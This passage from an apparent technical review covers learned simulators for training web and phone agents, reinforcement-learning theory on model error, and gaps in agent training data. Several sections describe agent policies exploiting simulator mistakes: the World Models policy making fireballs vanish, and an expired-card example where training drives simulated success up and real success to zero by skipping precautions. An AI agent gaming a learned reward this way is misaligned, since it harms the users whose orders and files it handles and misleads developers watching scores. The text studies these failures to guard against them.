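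The final scores share these weaknesses because the same Qwen3-VL-8B model assigned the rewards and graded the test. On a second test set with unfamiliar devices and tasks that span several apps, Code2World's score for whether the predicted screen follows from the action fell only slightly, to 92.7%, but its score for placing elements where they actually appeared fell from 71.4% to 55.5%. Yu and colleagues saw the same pattern in individual predictions that were well formed and suited the app but did not show the action's real result.

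A model that generates plausible pages can also add a warning that the real app doesn't have. If an app deletes files at the first tap but the simulator inserts a "Delete permanently?" dialog, the agent learns that the first tap is harmless. For an agent that will later work on a real phone, this is worse than a missing dialog, because the agent learns to rely on a chance to cancel that the real app doesn't offer. Zheng and colleagues warn more generally that incorrect safety cues from the model could lead an agent into harmful actions.

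Koh and colleagues' gWorld also writes HTML, but it trains on more data and needs no reinforcement learning. They took 260,000 transitions from four public collections of phone recordings. Gemini 3 Flash converted each real next screen into code. It also wrote reasoning that predicted that screen from the current one, though it had already seen the outcome. gWorld learns to write the reasoning and then the code through standard next-token prediction. It comes in 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions. Like DynaWeb's model, gWorld and Code2World read only the current screen.

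Across six test sets, three judge models rated 74.9% of the smaller gWorld's predictions and 79.6% of the larger one's as consistent with the action. The original 8-billion-parameter model scored 29.2%, partly because 40.1% of its pages failed to render, against 1.4% for gWorld. These judges weren't shown the real next screen either. In a separate study, twelve people who were shown it ranked anonymous predictions four at a time. The larger gWorld came first, with an average rank of 1.68. The smaller one averaged 2.16, almost level with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model at 2.19, even though the judge models rated only 51.5% of the Qwen model's predictions as consistent. People and judge models broadly agreed on the order of the models, but the smaller gWorld's lead over the Qwen model nearly disappeared when people could compare the predicted screens with the real one.

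Koh and colleagues estimate that generating a screen on four H200 GPUs takes 0.55 seconds with the smaller model and 1.3 seconds with the larger. The 0.55-second estimate is based on a speed of 20,000 tokens a second, which the GPUs probably reach only when they generate many screens at once. That suits training, where thousands of sessions can run in parallel, but an agent that needs a single screen would wait longer.

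### Listing what is on the screen

*MobileDreamer* reduces the screen to a text sketch. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MobileDreamer*, use text-recognition software to turn each screenshot into a list of elements, with a label, the text and the corners of a box for each:

`label=text; text="Totals"; bbox=[50,343,285,467]`

The world model, based on Qwen3-8B, takes the current list and an action and generates the next list. It is trained on 110,100 transitions, a little over half of them from AndroidControl and the rest from screens the developers annotated themselves. A list takes far less computation to generate than an image, but it omits colours and pictures. The printed example uses only the labels "text" and "image", so a list like it would not show that the "Delete" button is red or that it is a button.

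Ordinary token prediction suits such lists poorly. It penalises a model for listing the right elements in a different order, or for placing a box one pixel too far to the left. Cao and colleagues therefore pair each predicted element with a real one, using this cost:

$$C(\hat{e}, e) = \lambda_{\text{bbox}}\big(1 - \text{IoU}(\hat{b}, b)\big) - \lambda_{\text{label}} \log \hat{p}(\ell) + \lambda_{\text{text}}\big(1 - \cos(\phi(\hat{\tau}), \phi(\tau))\big)$$

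The first term measures how little the boxes $\hat{b}$ and $b$ overlap, where IoU is their shared area divided by their combined area. The second is small when the model gives the correct label $\ell$ a high probability. The third uses an embedding model $\phi$ to compare the meanings of the two texts. An algorithm finds the pairing with the lowest total cost, and the training loss adds the average cost per pair to the ordinary token loss.

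This average covers only paired elements, so it can miss omissions. If the real screen has twelve elements and the prediction has ten, at least two real elements have no partner and don't count towards the average. If one of them is the text "Invoice March can't be recovered", only the token loss penalises the model for leaving it out.

The test results suggest that omissions are common. About 82% of the elements MobileDreamer predicted had a match on the real screen, but only 71% of the real elements had a match in the prediction, compared with 42% for the baseline version of Qwen3-8B. The matching rule is also lenient, since an element passes if either its position or its text is close enough. "Invoice April" in the right place therefore counts as correct, as does "Invoice March can be recovered", which differs from the real warning by two characters but reverses its meaning.

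### Predicting numbers instead of a screen

Yu and colleagues argue that an agent can choose between actions without a picture of the next screen. Their model, also based on Qwen3-VL-8B, reads the screenshot, the goal, the last six actions and three candidate actions, and condenses them into 4,096 numbers. One small component uses these numbers to score the candidates. During training, another uses them to predict a vector $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ for the next screen. An unmodified copy of Qwen3-VL-8B produces the target $z_{t+1}$ by encoding the real next screenshot.

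The loss rewards the model for bringing its prediction close to the real next screen and keeping it away from others:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Transition}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\hat{z}_{t+1} \cdot z_{t+1}/\tau)}{\exp(\hat{z}_{t+1} \cdot z_{t+1}/\tau) + \sum_{n \in \mathcal{N}} \exp(\hat{z}_{t+1} \cdot n/\tau)}$$

All vectors have length one, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates them. The set $\mathcal{N}$ contains the current screen, which discourages the model from copying it, and up to 384 screens from recent training examples. The total loss adds this term to an ordinary loss for picking the right candidate. Training used 14,276 examples and took eight hours on one A6000 GPU.

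After training, the developers discard the component that predicts the next screen and keep only the candidate scores, which makes the method very fast. Yu and colleagues measured how many seconds each agent took per step when different world models evaluated the same three candidates.

| Agent | No world model | Latent model | Code2World | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 9.3 | 135.2 |
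| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 8.0 | 8.5 | 21.2 | 194.5 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 2.1 | 2.2 | 9.0 | 100.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.7 | 4.8 | 14.9 | 171.7 |

Learning to predict the next screen accounts for only part of the benefit. Qwen3-VL-8B completed 27.7% of a set of live Android tasks alone and 36.4% with a version that learned only to score candidates. Adding next-screen prediction raised the completion rate to 38.2%, and adding the loss described above raised it to 40.2%.

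The loss does little to train the model to pick up the name in a deletion dialog. Dialogs for "Invoice March" and "Invoice April" probably have very similar vectors, and the model learns to separate them only if both kinds of screen appear close together in training. The training also covers only the action that a person took at each step. If the person tapped "Share" and the agent had proposed the bin icon, the model learns that "Share" was the better choice but not what the bin icon would have done. The finished model produces no screen, so developers can't check a prediction for a missing warning or generate a session for an agent to practise on.

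## What reinforcement learning theory says about errors in a learned simulator

Researchers trained agents on the predictions of learned models decades before web agents existed. Working with mazes, video games and simulated robots, they found that a model's small errors accumulate over a long simulated session, and that training steers the agent towards whichever errors raise its score.

### Dyna: real steps mixed with simulated ones

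Richard Sutton introduced Dyna in 1990. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* tests it in a maze on a 6-by-9 grid, with a reward only at the goal. After each real step, the program updates its world model with what happened, then takes hypothetical steps inside the model and learns from them exactly as it does from real ones. With 100 hypothetical steps for every real step, the program had generally found the shortest route by its fourth trip. Without hypothetical steps, it learned much more slowly, because each early trip taught it only one more step of the route.

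Sutton also changed the maze partway through. When a barrier closed the short route, the model still predicted that it was open. Two of the three versions of Dyna tried the blocked route, failed, and reliably found the other route after about 800 steps. In a second test, a shortcut opened, and only a version that earned a bonus for retrying neglected actions found it.

*Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, explains that an agent can discover when its model is too optimistic, because it goes after the reward the model predicts and finds that it isn't there. If the model is too pessimistic, the agent stays away and may never discover the error.

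A Dyna agent corrects the first kind of error only because it keeps acting in the real environment. An agent that practises entirely on simulated pages can't discover that a predicted order confirmation was false. DynaWeb, which is inspired by Dyna, mixes recorded expert sessions into the training. But if the expert always replaced an expired card before ordering, the recordings can't show what would have happened if the expert had ordered with the expired card.

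### World Models: a policy that put out fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a policy entirely inside a learned model of a video game, without any steps in the actual game. In the game, monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They first recorded 10,000 games played at random and used them to train the model to predict the next frame, in compressed form, and whether the player would die.

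In early runs, the policy learned to move in ways that stopped the model's monsters from firing. Sometimes its movements made a fireball vanish as it began to form. None of this worked in the actual game. The policy had the unusual advantage of reading the model's internal memory as well as the predicted frames, whereas a web agent reads only the predicted page.

Ha and Schmidhuber made the model harder to exploit by raising its temperature, a setting that controls how random its predictions are. The table gives average scores for policies trained at each temperature.

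| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two policies that scored almost perfectly in the model did slightly worse in the actual game than a player moving at random, who scored 210. At a temperature of 0.10, the policy didn't need a trick to score well in the model, because the model kept to its most likely prediction and its monsters never fired, whatever the policy did.

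Too much randomness also hurt, because it made the simulated game too hard to learn from. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best setting, 1.15, only by testing agents in the actual game. For a shopping agent, the equivalent test would be to have it place orders in a real shop or a working copy of one.

### Short rollouts from real states

Model-based policy optimization, or MBPO, limits how long the agent stays in the learned simulation. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) let an agent act in its environment and stored every state it visited. The model starts from one of those states and predicts only a few steps ahead, and the policy trains on many such short rollouts. The environments were standard control tasks in a physics program, which stood in for reality.

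On a task with a four-legged body, MBPO matched in 300,000 environment steps the performance of a leading model-free method after 3 million. On a one-legged hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse policies, although they were accurate enough to use, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning.

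These experiments are also the best evidence that exploitation is avoidable. The hopper policy's scores in the model closely tracked its scores in the environment, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real score. Short rollouts probably explain much of this, but Janner and colleagues also drew each prediction at random from a group of separately trained models, which makes it harder for a policy to rely on one model's mistake. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), MBPO's updates often use 5 to 20 times as many simulated steps as real ones, but the real steps are still needed to counter the model's bias.

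A developer could apply the idea to a website by starting from a recorded checkout page and simulating only the last few clicks. That would remove the errors that build up on the way to the checkout, but it wouldn't correct a wrong prediction of the final click's result. Short rollouts suit tasks that give a reward at every step. Web agents usually receive one score at the end of the session, so the judge would have nothing to score in a few steps from the middle of a task.

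### How small errors add up

Suppose a model predicts each page correctly with probability $p$, and whether it is right at one step has no bearing on the next. The chance that an entire rollout of $T$ steps is right is then

$$P(\text{no errors in } T \text{ steps}) = p^T$$

For $p = 0.95$ and $T = 30$, this comes to about 21%. Increasing $p$ to 0.99 raises it to about 74%, and getting nine in ten sessions entirely right would require a per-step accuracy of about 99.65%. The first error occurs on average at step 20 when $p = 0.95$ and at step 100 when $p = 0.99$. Purchases come late in a session, so a simulated checkout page often depends on a long sequence of earlier predictions.

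The 21% figure assumes that errors are independent, which makes it too pessimistic in one respect. Errors tend to cluster because some sites are harder to predict than others. A model that is always right on 95% of sites and always wrong on the rest also has an average accuracy of 95%, but if each session stays on one site, 95% of its sessions contain no errors.

The formula $p^T$ also leaves out what happens after the first error. The model then has to continue from a page that no real site produced, so its next prediction may be worse than its usual accuracy suggests, though it may also recover. For example, a wrong menu label disappears when the agent moves to another page, while a wrong basket total can persist through to the receipt. Talvitie's *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* studies a method that trains a model to correct itself after its own mistakes,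 and derives an error bound that depends on this ability. Finally, $p^T$ counts every error equally, whether it is a misplaced advertisement or a false confirmation.

### The simulation lemma

A standard theorem called the simulation lemma converts errors at single steps into a limit on how far the model can misjudge a policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it in this form, for rewards between 0 and 1:

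$$\left|V^\pi_s - \hat{V}^\pi_s\right| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

- $V^\pi_s$ is the value of policy $\pi$ from state $s$, meaning the total reward it can expect in the real environment. $\hat{V}^\pi_s$ is the same quantity in the model.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks each reward according to how far in the future it lies. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as an effective number of steps. For $\gamma = 0.95$ it is 20, which is also the highest possible value.
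- $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in the expected reward for one step. The agent can suffer it at every step, hence the division by $1-\gamma$.
- $\epsilon_T$ is the largest error in predicting the next state. To compute it for one state, add up the differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every possible next state. The sum runs from 0 to 2, so a model that misplaces 5% of the probability has an $\epsilon_T$ of 0.1.

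The prediction error has a squared denominator because the model can make an error at any step within the effective horizon, and each error can distort the estimate of all the reward that follows. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from this that errors in the predicted state matter more than errors in the reward.

With $\gamma = 0.95$, no reward error and 5% of the probability misplaced, the lemma allows the model to be off by 19 out of a possible 20, which is almost no guarantee. Lobel and Parr show that the original proof is wasteful, since it effectively lets the model misplace more than all of the probability. Their replacement is the tightest bound possible:

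$$\left|V^\pi_s - \hat{V}^\pi_s\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

In the same example, it allows an error of 9.7. With 1% of the probability misplaced, the two bounds are close, at 3.8 and 3.2. A policy chosen because it is the best in the model can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the bound.

Lobel and Parr's proof also supports the $p^T$ calculation without assuming that errors at different steps are independent. After $t$ steps, the real and simulated distributions of states still overlap by at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$. If $\epsilon_T/2$ is 5%, the overlap after 30 steps is at least 21%, the same figure as before. For an agent that earns a single score of 0 or 1 at the end, the simulated success rate could therefore differ from the real one by as much as 79 percentage points.

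These results require the error limit to hold in *every* state. A benchmark score of 95% is an average over test pages, so it doesn't provide such a limit. If the model is always wrong on one kind of checkout page, $\epsilon_T$ equals 2, and even the tight bound allows an error of 19 out of 20.

### How training seeks out the model's mistakes

The lemma describes the worst case for a given policy. Training makes bad cases more likely because it selects policies by their score in the model. Suppose five methods of completing a task all succeed 80% of the time, and the model's estimate for each is off by up to 10 points in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. The errors average zero, but the method with the highest estimate is overrated by about 7 points on average. With 50 methods, the average overestimate rises to almost 10 points.

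This can teach an agent a bad habit, such as placing orders with an expired card. Suppose that in every practice task the card saved with the shop has expired. The agent can click "Place order" at once, which the real shop will refuse, or enter a new card first. The world model learned from sessions in which people had already replaced expired cards, so it confirms 97% of orders whatever card is on file. Entering a new card takes four extra steps, and each has a 2% chance of making the session fail, in both the simulation and the real shop.

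| What the agent does | Success in the simulation | Success in the real shop |
|---|---|---|
| Places the order at once | 97% | 0% |
| Enters a new card, then places the order | 89% | 89% |

An agent that initially enters a new card 60% of the time succeeds in about 92% of simulated sessions and 54% of real ones. Skipping the card scores higher in the simulation, so training makes the agent skip it more often. Once the agent always skips it, simulated success has risen to 97% and real success has fallen to zero, but a developer who watched only the simulated score would see steady improvement.

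The expired card does limited damage because the shop refuses the order. But the same arithmetic favors skipping any precaution that takes extra steps and prevents a failure the model doesn't generate, such as rereading the delivery address before paying or checking which file is selected before deleting it.

Robotics researchers have run into this problem in practice. In an example from *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026), a policy takes a shortcut that reaches the goal quickly in simulation but leaves the robot stuck in the real world. One common defence is to penalise the policy for differing from another policy that learned from real experience. The policy barely improves if the penalty is too strong and can still exploit the simulator if it is too weak.

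### Why a good average doesn't protect rare actions

The model in the card example could do very well on its own training data. Suppose developers have 10,000 recorded steps, and someone tries to pay with an expired card in only two of them. A model that confirms both orders and gets everything else right is 99.98% accurate.

Now suppose the trained agent works in sessions of ten steps, and in one session out of five it orders with an expired card. That is 200 steps in every 10,000, a hundred times the rate in the recordings. The model hasn't changed, but its error rate on this agent's steps is 2% instead of 0.02%, and a fifth of the agent's sessions end in a false success. The model learned from one mixture of situations and now has to predict another, which researchers call distribution shift.

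Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, measure the shift with a coverage constant $\kappa$:

$$d_\pi(s,a) \le \kappa \, d_{\text{data}}(s,a) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ under consideration}$$

Here $d_\pi(s,a)$ is how often policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $d_{\text{data}}(s,a)$ is how often that pair occurs in the data. The gap between simulated and real value is at most the average error on the data multiplied by $\kappa$ and some constants. In the card example, $\kappa$ is at least 100. If the recordings contained no order with an expired card, no finite $\kappa$ would exist and the guarantee would not hold.

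Experiments are needed to determine how fast a learned model loses accuracy as the policy changes. Janner and colleagues trained a model on one policy's data, then measured its error as the policy kept changing. The error grew as the policy moved further from the original, but it grew more slowly when the model had been trained on more data. Without this finding, the best rollout length under their theory would be zero, meaning the model would not be used at all.

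Dann and colleagues propose training the simulator against an opponent that looks for exploitable errors. They prove that this search amounts to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which an explorer is rewarded for reaching transitions the model predicts badly. In their simple control tasks, the method cut errors in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. But the explorer has to act in the true environment. In a live shop, it would earn rewards by trying expired cards, double clicks and unusual cancellations, which are the experiments that simulation is supposed to make unnecessary. The explorer would therefore need a working copy of the shop.

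### What carries over to language models

The theory's math on compounding errors and selection applies to any imperfect model, including a language model that writes web pages, but several of the theory's other assumptions fit this case poorly.

The simulation lemma compares two environments with the same states, but a web world model predicts only what is visible. If no page has shown the expiry date of a customer's payment card, the model can at best learn how often orders fail, however much data it has. That rate depends on how careful the recorded customers were, so it will be wrong for a less careful agent.

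A second difference is that Dann and colleagues' main analysis assumes a known reward, whereas the score for a simulated web session comes from a judge model that reads predicted pages. A false confirmation therefore makes both the page and the reward wrong. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), which develops a simulator based on a language model, argues that accurate rewards and consistency with the domain matter more than reproducing each state exactly. This is a good reason to tolerate a reworded menu. However, the paper's proof that gains in simulation carry over to the real environment requires the simulated gain to exceed the model's error in estimating the policy's value before and after training. In the card example, the gain is about 5 points and the error after training is 97, so the proof does not apply.

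Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy of raising the temperature may not transfer well either. Suppose a language model generating a page gives "confirmed" a probability of 99.9% and "declined" 0.1%. Raising the temperature to 1.15 increases the probability of "declined" only to about 0.25%. It also adds randomness to every other word on the page, including product names and prices. Developers can instead insert failures deliberately. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, recommend testing agents with timeouts, partial failures and incomplete responses, because agents trained under idealised conditions learn to act as if every action succeeds immediately.

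Pretraining is the largest difference, and it mostly helps. The robot models in Janner and colleagues' experiments were trained only on recorded steps. A language model has also been trained on help pages, forum posts and program code that describe expired cards, failed payments and deleted accounts, so it may predict a refusal correctly even if no recorded session contains one. An infinite $\kappa$ means only that the recordings give no guarantee for that action. The agent usually starts from a language model too, and may already be able to replace an expired card before agent training begins.

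This knowledge is general, though, and shops differ. One may check the expiry date as soon as the customer clicks "Place order", while another accepts the order and emails about the failed payment a day later. Further training can also work against this knowledge. If nearly every recorded order went through, the model may learn to confirm an order even when it could have recognised that the card had expired.

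## Which purchases, deletions and submissions are missing from the training data

A world model trained on recorded browser sessions can learn how often a shop refuses a payment only if some of those sessions include attempts to pay. Developers who record sessions on live sites have good reason to prevent such attempts, because a crawler that placed real orders would cost them money. One that posted messages or deleted records could harm strangers. The developers' published procedures show which actions they ruled out and how they cleaned the recordings.

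### WebWorld's rules for live sites

The agents that explored live sites for WebWorld worked from four prompts, which Xiao and colleagues print in full. The strictest, for agents that explore a site out of curiosity, bans paying, deleting, posting, submitting forms, registering and logging in, so an agent that obeys it produces almost no consequential actions.

Two other prompts have narrower restrictions. Under one, agents invent their own task but must avoid high-risk or privacy-sensitive operations, with payments given as the example. Under the other, tasks must combine typing, selecting and clicking, and must not involve payments or real personal information. Neither prompt mentions deleting or posting, so each agent had to decide whether a public comment counted as high-risk.

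The prompt for long chains of dependent steps doesn't ban any actions. It rates filling in a three-step form far above clicking three news headlines, and it includes instructions to take actions that change the current page, such as typing, selecting and ticking boxes. Most of those changes are temporary. The prompt's shopping example stops at "add to cart", several steps before an order. An agent could have gone further, but Xiao and colleagues don't report how many of the explored sessions came from each prompt.

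Xiao and colleagues describe no banned actions for WebWorld's random crawler. It filled in forms, so it may well have signed up for newsletters or sent contact messages, but it is unlikely to have bought anything. If a purchase took only five particular actions in order, and each page offered 20 possible actions, a random crawler would get all five right about once in 3.2 million tries. WebWorld contains fewer than 300,000 crawls. Xiao and colleagues also say they didn't use invented identities for filling in forms, so the crawler probably had no consistent name, address and card number to enter. It also obeyed robots.txt, the file in which a site lists pages that crawlers should avoid, and shops often list their basket and checkout pages there.

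Xiao and colleagues state that their data comes only from publicly accessible pages, which leaves out saved cards, past orders, private messages and stored files. Deleting stored data usually requires an account, so this restriction probably excludes a larger number of consequential actions than all the bans in the prompts combined.

The assigned tasks, such as booking a flight, are the most likely source of purchases. But Xiao and colleagues don't say where a booking should stop, or what name and card an agent should use. Their prompt for a later stage, in which agents practise inside WebWorld, turns the goal of booking a one-way flight from New York to London into filling in the search form and checking the results. If the agents on live sites understood booking in the same way, many of their successful booking tasks ended at a list of flights.

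### How the filters could remove refusals

Xiao and colleagues dropped transitions with no visible change and, among sessions with a set task, kept only the successful ones. These filters may have removed declined payments and rejected forms, but this is an inference from the rules. The paper doesn't mention such outcomes in connection with either filter, and confirming the inference would require the discarded sessions.

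A shop may respond to "Place order" with the message "Your card was declined". The page has changed, so the transition passes the first filter. If the agent then gives up, the success filter removes the whole failed session. If the agent enters another card and completes the order, the session stays in the data, including the refusal. The recordings would then contain only the refusals that agents overcame. A model trained on them could learn to predict that an order will eventually go through after a card is declined.

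Rejected forms can be missing from the training data for a different reason. When a customer leaves a required field empty and clicks "Submit", many browsers show their own warning, which isn't part of the page's markup. The recorded accessibility tree may then look the same before and after the click, in which case the filter treats the rejection like a slow page load.

Together, these filters could remove many failures from the training data. Suppose agents tried to submit 1,000 bookings, each at the end of its own session, and the sites confirmed 700, refused 200 with a message and gave no visible response to 100. Dropping the unchanged pages lowers the failure rate from 30% to 22% (200 of 900), and keeping only successful sessions lowers it to zero. Such filtering could contribute to WebWorld's over-optimistic predictions, though Xiao and colleagues don't test whether it does.

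The crawled and explored sessions don't go through the success filter, so they can still contain refusals. Most are probably trivial, such as a search form that rejects a search with no date. To get a refusal from a bank, the crawler would have had to enter a card number that looks valid, and it probably had none.

### Why the action counts don't settle it

WebWorld reports action counts only by type, so the counts don't distinguish a click that places an order from one that closes a cookie notice.

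At WebWorld's proportions, 1,000 actions would include about 773 clicks and 51 filled fields. The sample may contain no orders if every filled field is a search box, or six if the fields belong to guest checkouts with eight fields each, and the published shares would be the same in both cases. It could contain more than six, because a customer with saved details can order without typing. Pressing Enter can also submit a form, and WebWorld counts it among the key presses, which make up 0.55% of actions.

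### Other recordings of live sites

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which presents WebDreamer, gives submitting an order, creating an account and changing privacy settings as examples of actions that change a site's state or can't be undone. To train WebDreamer's world model, Gu, Zhang and colleagues collected 3.1 million random interactions with live pages, starting from addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They then removed failed interactions, pages that blocked automation and "potentially harmful data".

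They never define that last phrase. It could mean pages with harmful content, or actions that might do harm, such as purchases. Under either reading, the data probably contains few orders. The interactions are spread over 1.2 million addresses, about 2.5 per address, and the average interaction was the fourth or fifth in its session. The only typed text they describe generating is search queries. "Failed interactions" is also ambiguous because it could cover both a click the browser couldn't perform and a form the site refused.

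Tutorials look like a better source of consequential actions, because people write them for tasks such as cancelling a subscription or closing an account. In *AgentTrek*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2024) had an agent follow written tutorials on real websites and collected 10,398 sessions on 127 sites. Each tutorial lists its prerequisites, which could include an account, but the researchers don't say in their description of the procedure whether the agent had any accounts.

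A judge model then kept only the attempts that followed the instructions and completed every key part of the task. Running and judging 1,000 attempts cost about $219, and each session in the final dataset cost $0.55, which implies that the judge rejected about 60% of attempts. Those would include attempts in which the agent reached a login page without a password. The judge was correct on 84% of the replayed tutorials that people also checked. Xu and colleagues list its inputs as the task, the actions and the agent's reasoning, but not the pages, so if a site refused an action and the agent overlooked it, the judge could count the attempt as a success.

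People can supply details that a crawler lacks. For *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023), paid workers proposed and demonstrated 2,350 tasks on 137 live sites. The researchers then checked every demonstration, cut unnecessary steps from 187 and made the endings consistent. For example, a task to find a certain item ends at the search results. This gives agents clean examples to imitate, but a mistyped card number and the error message that follows are the kind of steps a reviewer would cut. Xiao and colleagues took the seeds for WebWorld's set tasks from Mind2Web, so if the workers rarely proposed tasks that ended in a purchase, WebWorld's variations on those tasks probably rarely do so either.

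Ding and colleagues trained DynaWeb's world model on NNetNav, a public collection of agent sessions from live sites and from WebArena's copies of websites. They removed sessions with missing pages, invalid actions or inconsistent state transitions, but don't explain what makes a transition inconsistent. They might have removed a session in which a click on "Place order" led back to the checkout page, even if that happened because the shop refused the order.

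Besides removing unchanged screens from the data for *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen team discarded web, phone and desktop sessions that ran into HTTP errors (the codes a server returns when a request fails) or CAPTCHAs (puzzles that check whether a visitor is human). It also skipped turns in which an agent produced unusable output, received an error and tried again. These rules are meant to remove broken sessions, but some servers also use HTTP error codes to reject an invalid form or a payment. If the filter doesn't check the reason for the code, it removes those rejections too. The team recommends simulation for tasks that can't be run for real because they involve irreversible operations, and real recordings of those tasks are the hardest to obtain.

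### Copies of websites that developers can reset

With a working copy of a website, developers can collect commit steps without causing harm. On WebArena's copies, an agent can place an order, post to the forum or delete a software project, and the developers can then restore the original state. Gu and colleagues describe a search method that returns to an earlier page by resetting the copy and repeating the actions that led there, which they note isn't feasible on a real site. Their instructions to agents also point to a page that lists account names and passwords, so the agents can log in.

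For *WebSynthesis* (2025), Gao, Ye and colleagues trained a world model on random exploration of WebArena. Xiao and colleagues, who retrained one of their own models on about 27,000 examples from that project for comparison, describe the data as typical of WebArena, with page loads that follow a form submission. This small collection may therefore contain a higher share of completed forms than WebWorld's million items. But a search is also a form submission, and random exploration is no more likely to complete a long checkout on WebArena's copied sites than on live ones. Agents given set tasks would complete checkouts more often.

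WebWorld's data probably includes some sessions from copied sites, because its open-source recordings appear to include OS-Genesis, which Gao and colleagues describe as 7,400 trajectories from WebArena. But the open-source recordings are only a small part of the data.

Copied sites also leave gaps in the data. WebArena has one shop, so a model trained on a thousand orders there learns only one shop's rules. Card payments can fail only if the developers have connected the shop to a payment service that sometimes refuses them, which is fairly easy to do because payment companies provide test card numbers that trigger refusals. No warehouse receives the orders, so later events, such as a cancellation that arrives after dispatch, occur only if developers program them. Sessions from live sites cover far more businesses, but they tend to stop before the commit step.

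Gao and colleagues also keep failed attempts, which most of the other collections discard. Their agent tries several actions from each page inside the world model, and a language model turns the unsuccessful branches into examples in which the agent recognises its mistake and goes back. Going back is the right correction after following the wrong link, but it doesn't cancel an order placed by mistake. Their system also stores each predicted page under its address and reuses it when the agent returns to that address. If the agent opened its list of orders before and after cancelling one, the list would therefore look the same both times.

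The table compares the collections. "No rule" means that the main description of the collection procedure neither allows nor forbids the action.

| Source | Logins | Payments | Deletions | Failed outcomes | What the procedure makes explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues: curiosity prompt | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Kept if the page changed | All three bans |
| Xiao and colleagues: own-task and combined-action prompts | Not named | Forbidden | Not named | Kept if the page changed | The payment ban, with a vaguer ban on high-risk actions |
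| Xiao and colleagues: long-dependency prompt | No rule | No rule | No rule | Kept if the page changed | A preference for actions that change the page |
| Xiao and colleagues: random crawler | No rule, but public pages only | No rule | No rule | Kept if the page changed | That the crawler fills in forms |
| Xiao and colleagues: set tasks | No rule, but public pages only | No rule, though goals include bookings | No rule | Failed sessions removed | The success filter |
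| Gu and colleagues | No rule | Possibly removed as harmful | Possibly removed as harmful | "Failed interactions" removed | The filters, without definitions |
| Xu and colleagues | No rule | No rule | No rule | Failed sessions removed | The success filter |
| Deng and colleagues | No rule | No rule | No rule | Unnecessary steps cut | The review of each demonstration |
| Ding and colleagues | No rule | No rule | No rule | Erroneous sessions removed | The cleaning rules, in outline |
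| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | No rule | No rule | No rule | Sessions with HTTP errors removed, some retries skipped | The filters |
| Gao and colleagues | Harmless in the copy | Harmless in the copy | Harmless in the copy | No rule for the world model's data | That the data comes from WebArena |

The curiosity prompt is the only definite evidence of whether the training data includes logins, payments and deletions. In most other rows, it is unclear whether the action is common, rare or absent.

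### What pretraining can fill in

Missing recordings matter less if the model can already predict what usually happens. Gu and colleagues argue that language models have learned from pretraining on web text how websites are structured, and enough common sense to predict the results of actions. Their argument is convincing for typical wording, such as a deletion warning or a declined-card notice.

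Public text is a less convincing source for a particular site's rules, such as how long a file service keeps deleted files. A help page may explain the rule, but the model has to link it to the right site, and the site may have changed the rule since. Public text collections also contain mostly separate pages. They may include an order confirmation, but seldom with the checkout page and the click that produced it.

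Ding and colleagues tested how far this general knowledge goes by training agents in the same way with two simulators. Both simulators used GPT-oss-120b, but only one had been trained on recorded transitions. The agents completed 31.0% of WebArena's tasks after practising in the trained simulator and 20.9% after practising in the untrained one. The agent they started from completed 15.8%, so general knowledge may have helped, but half the practice sessions in each case were real recordings, which could also explain some of the gain. The scores cover all kinds of tasks, so they don't show whether the trained simulator's advantage was larger or smaller at commit steps.

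A world model's good general knowledge also makes gaps in its training data harder to notice. If the data doesn't include a shop's cancellation rule, the model can still write a cancellation page that reads like a real one.

### How to count the commit steps

An audit could replace much of this inference with numbers. Mind2Web and AgentTrek saved the network traffic of their sessions, so an auditor could start by listing every request that might have changed data on a server. Some of those requests only run a search or report visitor statistics. People or a judge model would have to grade the rest by their effect on others, as WebGuard's annotators did with actions on real sites.

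Button labels are a poor substitute for this traffic because they don't reliably show whether a click completes an action. In one *Qwen-AgentWorld* example, an agent taps "Buy Now" in a phone app and the model predicts a checkout sheet, so the tap doesn't place the order. If a dataset contains only the text of pages, an auditor would also have to check the page after each click for signs that the action went through, such as an order number.

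For every commit step, the audit should record the site, the kind of action and whether the site accepted it, refused it or showed no response. The number of sites matters because a model learns different things from a thousand orders at one shop than from one order at each of a thousand shops. Developers could also count these steps before and after each filter to see how many refusals it removed.

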